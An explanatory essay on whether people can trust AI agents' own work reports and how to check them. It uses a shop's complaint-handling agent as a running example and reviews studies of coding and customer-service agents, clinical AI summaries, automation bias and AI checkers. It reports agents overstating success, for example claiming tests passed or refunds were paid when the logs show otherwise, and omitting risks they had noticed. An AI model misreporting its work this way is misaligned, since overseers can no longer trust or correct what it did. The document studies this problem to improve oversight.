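A weekly count of wrongful refusals catches one kind of mistake, but most of the Monday report is the agent's description of its own work. Older software didn't describe its own work. An engineer decided what a cockpit display would show, and a formula produced the owner's refusal rate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that research on trust in automation has assumed a display that somebody designed. An agent's plan, commentary and closing report all come from the model that did the work.

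Managers have always faced this problem with people. An assistant who answered complaints for the owner and wrote a weekly account of his work might leave out the awkward parts, and the owner had no log of every step to check it against. AI agents leave execution logs, so researchers can compare thousands of reports with what the agents actually did. Three studies from autumn 2026 did this for coding agents.

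### Omissions, vague statements and false statements

An omission is something the report leaves out, as when the agent doesn't mention the teapot on Monday. A vague statement gives too little detail to act on, such as "a few refusals depended on dates". A false statement contradicts the records, like the agent's claim that all 12 refusals fell outside the policy. An unsupported statement may be true, but the agent lacks the evidence to make it, as when it reads two friendly messages and writes that customers like its new replies.

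These faults need different kinds of checking. The owner can test the statement about the 12 refusals by opening 12 rows. If the report omits something, she has nothing to look up, so she has to read the records, decide what matters and check whether the report covers it. When a statement is vague, she at least knows where to look, provided she can still open the table.

### One action in eleven

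Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. It contains 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls. A language model split each closing report into separate claims, such as "I fixed the login page". The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, by looking for a shared file name or command or, failing that, by asking a model. If L is the log and R is the report, omission is:

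Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R matches) / (number of actions in L)

If the agent in the teapot case reported that it had refused the refund and told the customer, its report would match two of its three tool calls and leave out the order lookup, so omission would be 1/3.

Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, so reports referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this is because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even if each claim matched a different action, omission would be 0.93. The formula also undercounts the actions covered by general statements. "I answered all 120 complaints" covers 360 tool calls in the shop, but it would count as a reference to one.

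The researchers also gave each report to a model and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the result with F1, which combines how much of the reconstruction is correct with how much of the log it covers. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the average was 0.202. A short report lowers this score too, since a reader who correctly lists four of 59 actions scores 0.13.

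Reports on code that developers later changed or removed had an omission rate only 1.6 percentage points higher than that of other reports. The owner can therefore infer little about whether something went wrong from how short or full a Monday report is.

Two of the study's measures relied on a language model's judgement, and the researchers checked both by hand. The model was accurate enough at extracting the agent's plan from its messages, with an F1 of 0.814 against a preset threshold of 0.75. It failed at judging whether the log supported a claim. In a sample of 99 claims, it marked 67% as supported, while the researchers marked 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. They did use its matches to calculate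 omission, reasoning that lenient matching can only make reports look more complete.

Some of the hand-checked claims were plainly false. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no command to run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agents may have believed they had reached these results. The shop's agent could likewise report a refund when it had only looked up the order.

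### Reports that resemble the plan

An agent often announces a plan before it starts. The shop's agent might write that it will look at the photograph in each complaint, skip the photographs when the queue gets long, and still report a careful review of the evidence. To look for this pattern, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six types of action. They then calculated:

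Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

C(R, P) is the share of the report's sequence that also occurs in the plan in the same order, and C(R, L) is the same measure for the log. If C(R, P) is greater than C(R, L), the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

The median Rep across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so Rep cannot be positive. But the formula doesn't require Rep to be positive when an agent abandons its plan, and in those sessions it usually was. Rep is a rough measure, based on only six types of action and about four claims per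 report, and it gives no evidence that agents intend to mislead anyone.

### What a reader can learn from the reports

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader could find out about the work, which is closer to what the owner needs to know. They gave an agent 37 tasks, each to repair a known fault in public software. The agent received four instructions in turn, to investigate, make the repair, test it and assess the remaining risks, and it reported after each one. A model then extracted facts from the full record of the session and turned them into questions with reference answers. The same model tried to answer 4,799 of these questions from different material. Correct answers scored one point and partly correct answers scored half a point.

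| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| The text in the terminal window | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record of the session | 167,389 | 92.7% |

A programmer can watch the agent work in the terminal window, although the window may shorten long outputs. The full record contains every tool call, every result and the model's reasoning. Readers given the record without the reasoning still scored 89.0%, so most of the missing information was in the actions and results.

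One task involved Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent noticed that after its repair, some sites might crash instead of logging users out, as they should, when users changed their password and then visited from another device. None of the agent's reports explained this danger. A reader with the full record answered the question about it correctly in all three attempts, and a reader with only the reports failed all three.

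The reports left out information even when the agent's work succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed that the agent had repaired the fault in 30 of the 37 tasks. At the end of those 30 tasks, readers of the reports scored 57.1%, while readers of the full record scored 91.9%.

Some features of the study favour the full record. The questions came from it, and the researchers dropped 54 questions that readers of the full record could not answer, although this widened the gap by only about half a percentage point. One model wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. When Xu and colleagues repeated the process with a different model, the gap was 39.8 points instead of 40.7. The tasks were not a random sample, but the gap was larger, at 46.2 points, in 39 further tasks. The biggest limitation is that all the readers were models. A person would struggle to read 167,000 characters,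 about the length of a short novel, and would probably remember less of it than a model would.

### Why a brief mention did not help

The reports mentioned many of the missing facts, but without enough detail. Two people examined 195 of the missing facts, and by their estimates, these partly reported facts made up 55% or 59% of the gap. Facts that the reports never mentioned made up 42% or 34%. In one case, an agent wrote that it had tested its work with a fake version of a database program. It had written two scripts with different purposes, but the report didn't name them or explain what each did.

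Xu and colleagues took 99 such cases and added another mention of the subject to the report. Scores fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. When they added evidence from the session record instead, scores were 18.9 points higher than with the mention alone. They could see the reference answer when they chose that evidence, and some of it nearly gave the answer away. Without the 11 cases where this was most obvious, the gain was 13.8 points.

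A report can mention a subject and still leave out the details needed to answer a question about it. Suppose someone asks the owner which date the agent counted from when it refused the teapot refund. If the agent reports only that it "considered the relevant dates", she can't answer. She needs to know that the agent counted from 1 September and that the teapot arrived on the 9th.

But the readers in this test had only the report. After reading the same vague sentence, the owner could open the row and find both dates. A brief mention may be much more useful to someone who can still reach the records, though the study didn't test this.

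### Unfaithful claims and what they cost

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) began with cases in SWE-chat where a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unfounded. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories. A few claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly over 100%.

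| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit and promised the user all the results, but the search page still asked for only 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without any test that isolated it |
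| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new version was running well, but the health check was for the old one |

The agents had usually done real work, such as editing files and passing tests, but then claimed more than the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". The teapot claim is closest to a misreported observation, because the order lookup returned dates that contradict the agent's verdict.

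After objecting, developers sent an average of 4.29 more messages to deal with the problem, and the agent spent an average of 12.71 minutes responding and running commands. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the gaps before the developer's next message, when the developer may have been reading or thinking. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although some were probably annoyed by the broken software rather than the report. The study couldn't measure the harm from false claims that nobody noticed, which may be greater.

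To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues checked a separate sample of 435 reports against the records of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100 of those. Reports with errors could still be useful, because a report had about six checkable claims on average and some errors were as minor as a wrong count. The researchers could not settle every claim, so they may have missed some unfaithful ones. The sample comes from developers who adopted agents early and agreed to publish their sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection, so the two studies do not provide independent evidence about other users.

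### Having another model check the report

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. They gave it their categories as a guide to what usually goes wrong. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple request. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 91% were unfaithful, compared with 79% for the simple request. The researchers' overall measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%.

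In one report, the agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that it loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The user had to press a button to load more, which FaithDetector detected and the simple request did not. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

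A similar check could have found the teapot error if it compared the claim about the 12 refusals with the delivery dates. It would need the execution log and the table, because the report alone contains nothing to check the claim against. FaithDetector also examines only what a report contains, so it would miss a serious complaint that the agent had left out. When it flags a claim, someone still has to decide whether the flag is correct. In the teapot case, the owner can do that in a minute or two if she can open the row.

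### Whether a good report should omit most actions

The owner would not want a list of 360 tool calls every Monday, so a report that omits 91% of the agent's actions may suit her. The omission rate alone is therefore a poor argument for keeping access to the table. The case for keeping access depends on whether agents leave out things that would have changed her decisions.

Xu and colleagues had two models separately judge whether the facts behind 200 of their questions would help a supervisor decide what to do next, assess progress or assess risk. Neither model saw the readers' scores. The models agreed on 87% of the questions that both managed to label. On the 125 scored questions about facts that both judged useful, readers of the reports scored 55.3% and readers of the full record scored 91.4%.

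The gap was wider, at about 50 points, for facts that the models labeled irrelevant, so the agents may have given some priority to relevant facts. But when the researchers adjusted the sample to match the full set of questions, that difference reversed under one model's labels. The models also labeled roughly three quarters of the facts relevant, and a busy supervisor might want far fewer. No person judged the relevance of these facts, so the real gap for important information could be smaller or larger than 36 points.

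The researchers also had a model play the supervisor and write the next instruction. When they added a fact that the reports had left out, the instruction changed in 72% of cases. Adding a fact that the reports already contained changed it in 53%, so much of the effect came from adding text of any kind. In a small manual check, only one of seven new instructions clearly addressed the added fact. These results are weak evidence that the missing facts would have led to better decisions.

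Letting the agent choose what to report has another drawback. The agent treated its refusal to refund the teapot as routine, and if it had recognised that the refusal was important enough to report, it would probably have paid the refund instead.

Reports can be improved without becoming much longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same length, readers scored roughly eight points higher. In another test, adding an ordinary summary to the existing reports raised scores only from 51.2% to 51.8%, while a longer addition focused on failures, facts, progress and the state of the system raised them to 68.6%. The owner could require the order number, both dates and the reason for every refusal. For 12 refusals a week, this would take less than a page, and the report would show the teapot error if the agent copied the dates correctly.

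### Asking the agent

The owner can ask the agent about anything missing from its report. Xu and colleagues tested this by copying the agent's session at each stage and putting the same questions to the copy, which had the session's history but could not call tools. The copy scored 93.6%, slightly above the readers of the full record, so the agent had the information but had left it out of its reports.

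This is good news for anyone who already has a question. But a model wrote the questions after reading the full record, so each one was about a fact in it. The question about Django asked why the risk of a crash was wider than the agent had first thought. Someone who had read only the reports would not have known of any crash risk.

The owner could instead ask a general question, such as whether anything might have gone wrong. The study's fourth instruction was close to this, asking the agent to assess the remaining risks. Readers of the reports still scored only about 57% at the end of the successful repairs, and the reports at that stage failed to explain the danger to Django sites, among other things. A general question may bring out some problems, but it is much less useful than knowing what to ask.

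The score of 93.6% also measures whether the agent remembered its work, not whether the work was right. If the owner asks about the teapot refund and the agent replies that the complaint came too late, it is accurately recalling its own mistake. The agent may have more trouble remembering on Monday what it did the previous Wednesday, unless the software keeps the session or gives it access to the log.

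### From coding to customer complaints

A programming task may involve dozens of actions in an unpredictable order, while each complaint to the shop takes about three calls and needs the same few facts. A short table could therefore cover the important details of the shop's refusals, but doing the same for a programming project would be much harder. However, a programmer often discovers a false report when the software fails again, whereas a customer who is politely refused may just go away, and the owner will never learn that the agent was wrong.

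The closest evidence for the shop comes from simulated customer service. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 conversations in which agents from eight model families handled tasks such as returns and flight changes for simulated customers. The simulation checked the final state of the database, so Advani could identify cases of what the paper calls false success, where an agent says it completed an action that did not happen. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had paid a refund when the database had no record of one.

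In the retail tasks, agents failed in 895 of 4,029 conversations and falsely announced success in 47% of those failures, or about one in ten of all retail conversations. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.2 falsely announced success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. A program sorted the closing messages by looking for words such as "successfully", and it agreed with a human reader in 91.5% of a sample of 200. These were benchmark tasks, and newer models may do better, so the owner shouldn't expect the same rate in her shop. But overstated success, the most common problem in Yang and colleagues' coding sessions, also occurs in customer service.

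False success was much rarer in the telecom tasks, at 3% of failures. In those tasks, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, which would be another reason to keep the records open. But telecom tasks differ from retail tasks in other ways, and they produced only 15 cases of false success, so Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

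Advani also had five models judge whether agents had succeeded, and they did little better than guessing. They tended to rate a task as successful when the agent's closing message was confident. A simple program that had learned which words accompany false success did considerably better. FaithDetector's results seem to conflict with these, possibly because Advani's judges were older models and gave a verdict on the whole task, while FaithDetector compared individual claims with the evidence. If the owner wants a second agent to check the first, she would do better to have it look up each refund in the payment records than to ask it whether the conversation seems to have gone well.

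### Errors in summaries of patient records

Hospitals use AI summaries for much the same reason as the owner does, because staff have more records than they have time to read. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a program that learned from older summaries which facts doctors usually include, then checked AI summaries for missing facts of that kind. For each of 25 hospital stays, two doctors reviewed the ten most likely omissions from the AI summary, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful. The true number could be higher, because the doctors reviewed only the omissions the program had picked out. The test did not compare the AI summaries with doctors' summaries, which also leave things out.

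Two other evaluations counted invented information as well as omissions, and both found more omissions. In one, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried a summary tool in 2024. Their comments on 147 summaries included 46 about missing information and five about false information. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, which explains some of the gaps. But it also left out facts from notes it had received, such as preparations for a kidney transplant. Kahl and colleagues suggest that doctors may need access to the source data to verify the summaries.

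Some clinics use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 356 drafts from their own consultations in 2024 and found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and errors that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. The physicians had been in the room, so they could recognise a missing symptom without searching for it. An owner whose agent answers every complaint no longer has that first-hand knowledge.

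People make mistakes in summaries too. At a Dutch hospital, reviewers compared 292 discharge summaries by doctors with AI versions for the same patients. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the AI versions were less complete but more concise, and about equally correct. Both reviewers trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. Someone who switched from an AI agent back to a human assistant might get somewhat fuller reports, but would still have reason to check the records now and then.

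AI assistants have also made many errors when answering questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers from four assistants. The EBU reported in its press release (2025) that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. The assistants have changed since then, and answering news questions is a different task from summarising a known set of records.

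All these rates depend on what the reviewers count as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Two AI models then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, and 15.4% contained an omission. Some errors were serious. Two of the scribes recorded what patients had said on the telephone as findings from a physical examination.

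Fox and colleagues then reviewed a fifth of the notes again, changing only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error, depending on the standard. A physician examined nine suspected errors that the strict reviewers had rejected and thought all nine were real, so the strict count was probably too low.

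Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.24% for coding reports could change in the same way under a stricter or looser definition of an unfaithful claim. The owner would have to choose a definition too. In the week of the teapot, she would find one false statement if she counted only what the agent wrote about the 12 refusals. To count every missing fact she would have wanted to know as well, she would first have to read the complaints.

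## Who checks the records, and how well

Suppose the shop owner keeps direct access to the complaints table, with both dates on every row, but never looks at it. The customer with the cracked teapot is then no better off than if the table did not exist. The argument for access depends on someone looking often enough, and a good deal of evidence shows that people seldom do.

### How often people open the sources behind an answer

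The largest studies concern web search, where Google often puts an AI summary, with links to its sources, above the ordinary results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. Of these summaries, 88% cited three or more sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

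Pew's researchers repeated the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen something different in March. Longer searches and questions also tend to produce summaries, which could explain some of the difference in clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the same data for the wording of each search and each person's habits, and the difference remains. The paper doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, because nobody assigned the summaries at random.

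People also rarely go from ChatGPT to outside websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, examined browsing on US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025 and found such visits in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% made no such visit in those ten months. Many of the sessions involved no web search and so had no sources to open. On the other hand, some of the visits were probably to use a tool or buy something, not to check an answer.

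People expect to check more often than this. In a survey commissioned by a publishers' association in Britain, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one link to a news or media site in an answer (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). The survey and the browsing data cover different countries and kinds of link, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people overestimate how often they check.

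Someone who asks how long to boil an egg has little reason to read three websites about it, so these findings don't prove that people are careless. But participants in a small study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), had more reason to check, because they were asked to judge whether answers were accurate. The twelve students used nine chat systems, and on every system they clicked on fewer than 25% of the references and held the cursor over fewer than 25% to see a preview. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with previews at about 22% and clicks at about 12%. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references.

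The shop owner has more at stake than these students, and she knows her business. But the report she has sounds reasonable, and she has other work waiting.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without the checking one would otherwise do. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes a standard definition that distinguishes two errors it can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't detect it. The owner makes this error if the complaint form breaks, the agent reports a quiet week and she doesn't notice the fault. In a commission error, a person follows the machine when it is wrong. This happens if the agent wrongly recommends refusing the teapot refund and the owner approves without looking at the dates.

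Complacency is a closely related problem. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions generally describe a person who is supposed to monitor an automated system, does so too rarely, and performs worse as a result.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a classic experiment that shows both kinds of error. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

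Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, because it was usually right. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students who worked alone. The owner and her agent may likewise make fewer mistakes together than she used to make alone, but the mistakes that remain will include more that she would once have noticed.

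Professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a computer falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could look for, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

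Simple remedies have had limited success. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither kind of error was reduced by adding another person to the crew, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, or telling students in training that they must verify. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts have it as well as beginners. The conclusion about training seems slightly too pessimistic given Skitka's result, but resolving to be more careful probably won't help an owner much.

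Giving people fewer things to do at once is more promising. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very well in both cases. So the owner may do better to spend half an hour on the complaints table alone than to glance at it all day while she packs parcels.

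People also sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which an automated aid recommended which way to manoeuvre. Participants followed it in 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. A more transparent version of the aid did not significantly change how often they followed bad advice.

### Approving an agent's actions

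Many agents ask for permission before they act, which in theory lets a person check every risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but the company also tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It paid 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

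Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The participants were also working on projects that weren't their own. More encouragingly, Anthropic also reports that when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and users see far fewer plans. If the owner had to approve all 360 of the agent's tool calls each week, she would probably soon approve them without reading. She would be more likely to pay attention to twelve proposed refusals, each with both dates.

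### Three studies of people checking an agent

The people in those experiments were busy with something else when the error appeared. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check an agent's work when checking is part of their job. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

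In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time. They could correct it or take over the browser at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass.

In the failed pizza order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant checked the log and believed its account of the agent's actions, without checking the cart itself, which was a click away.

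The aquarium task went wrong most often because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times. Participants noticed three times, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants also complained that the log was long and repetitive, which made it hard to go back to after doing something else.

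The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The steps in the teapot refusal would look reasonable too, since looking up the order, comparing dates and applying the 30-day rule is a sensible way to decide a refund.

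In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and participants could click on it to see the relevant step, screenshot or website. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

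The results are given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, then reduced slightly to correct for a small sample. The standard deviation measures how much the individual measurements vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary log and 230 seconds with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second saving gives a g of about −0.65 after the correction, which is negative because the time went down.

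| Outcome | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The new display hardly changed accuracy, which rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary log to 77.1% (37 of 48). The published averages imply that both extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers. Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but they were more confident in doing so with the new one.

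The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand to match the agent's account, so if the agent mistakenly reported meeting a requirement, the participant saw a tick. A display that helps people find evidence faster can also make an agent's mistakes more convincing.

All of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The participants knew more about agents than most people do. They also had a strong reason to check, and some redid the task in the browser, which several said they wouldn't do in everyday life. If people in these conditions miss nearly half the errors, the owner may well miss more in ordinary use.

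### When a check is worth the effort

Checking everything would be wasteful even for someone who never missed an error. A check pays if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent has made a harmful error, *d* is the chance that the check would find it, *L* is the loss that finding it would avoid, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the agent has prepared a $400 order for mugs from a supplier that doesn't accept returns. There is a 5% chance that the order is wrong, which would waste the whole $400, and a 50% chance that the owner would notice the error if she compared the order with her stock. Checking is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $400 = $10. If she values her time at $30 an hour, she can justify spending up to 20 minutes on it. If her chance of noticing is only 13.6%, as it was for people in Anthropic's test, the check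 is worth $2.72.

By the same rule, she should read every refusal but only a few of the approvals. If one refusal in 12 is wrong and she would recognise the error 90% of the time, reading a refusal for £42 is worth £3.15. At two minutes a row and £24 an hour, reading it costs her 80p. If one approval in 500 is wrong, reading an approval for the same amount is worth about 8p.

Losses from repeated errors are easy to leave out. A misunderstood rule will cause the same error again, so catching it once saves more than one refund. One wrongful £42 refusal a week adds up to £2,184 over a year. The result also depends on whose losses the owner counts. A wrongful refusal costs the customer £42, but the shop keeps the money and the owner loses only the customer's goodwill. If she considered only her own money, she might decide that the check wasn't worth 80p.

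The hardest number to find is *p*, the agent's error rate. If the owner has never opened the table, her only evidence about it is the agent's own reports, so she has to check some records before she can know how much checking is worthwhile.

### Drawing a random sample

A random sample can give her an estimate without reading everything. Suppose 1% of the shop's records contain an error. The chance that a record drawn at random is sound is 0.99, and the chance that *n* records are all sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of drawing at least one bad record is therefore:

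1 − 0.99^*n*

If 1% of records contain an error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. A shop that handles about 6,240 complaints a year would need 208 hours to read them all at two minutes each, but only about ten hours to read 299. A company with a million complaints would need to read practically the same number, because the sample size depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the total.

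If the owner finds no errors in 299 records, she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a rate just below 1% would still mean about 60 mishandled complaints a year, and the teapot's row has less than a 5% chance of being in her sample. She can use sampling to judge whether the agent is reliable in general, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake in a particular customer's complaint. It is also a poor way to find very rare errors. If one record in 10,000 is wrong, she would need to check about 30,000 to be fairly confident of finding an error.

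She needs 299 records if she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, she needs 598 for the same 95% chance. She can improve her chances by hiding the agent's decisions and reading a few records at a time.

She also has to draw the sample herself. The calculation works only if every record has the same chance of selection, and an agent that picks the records can accidentally break this condition. If she asks it for 299 typical complaints, it might leave out long arguments with customers because they seem unusual. If all the wrongful refusals led to long arguments, her chance of finding one would fall from 95% to zero, and a larger sample chosen the same way wouldn't help.

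Asking the agent for a random selection is better, but she still has to rely on it. It may draw fairly from a list that is missing some complaints, or pick records that only look random. She can instead export the whole table, number the rows, and use a spreadsheet's random-number function to choose the sample. She should do this after the agent has finished the week's work, so that nobody can give the chosen complaints special care. She should also compare the number of rows with the number of complaints in her inbox, since a complaint that never reached the table can't be in the sample.

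### Using a second AI to check the first

A second AI could read all 120 complaints every week, along with the execution log, in less time than the owner needs to read a handful. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%, and it did as well late in a session as at the start. The detector that Yang and colleagues built to compare agents' reports with their logs also caught most false claims. For routine checking, a good AI checker that can see the records will probably outperform a busy person.

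The checker's main weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent mishandles ten complaints out of 1,000. If the checker catches 90% of errors, whatever their cause, about one will remain. But if all ten errors occur because the owner's instructions to both systems say only "within 30 days" and both wrongly count from the order date, the checker will approve all ten.

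Language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A second model therefore adds less protection than its accuracy would suggest, though checking doesn't necessarily get worse as models improve, because better models make fewer errors in total.

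Buying the checker from another company may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with instructions meant to prevent a suspected cause. The paper's possible explanations include similar training and unwritten grading conventions. Unwritten conventions are common in small businesses too. If only the owner knows that loyal customers get an extra week, any AI checker will get those cases wrong.

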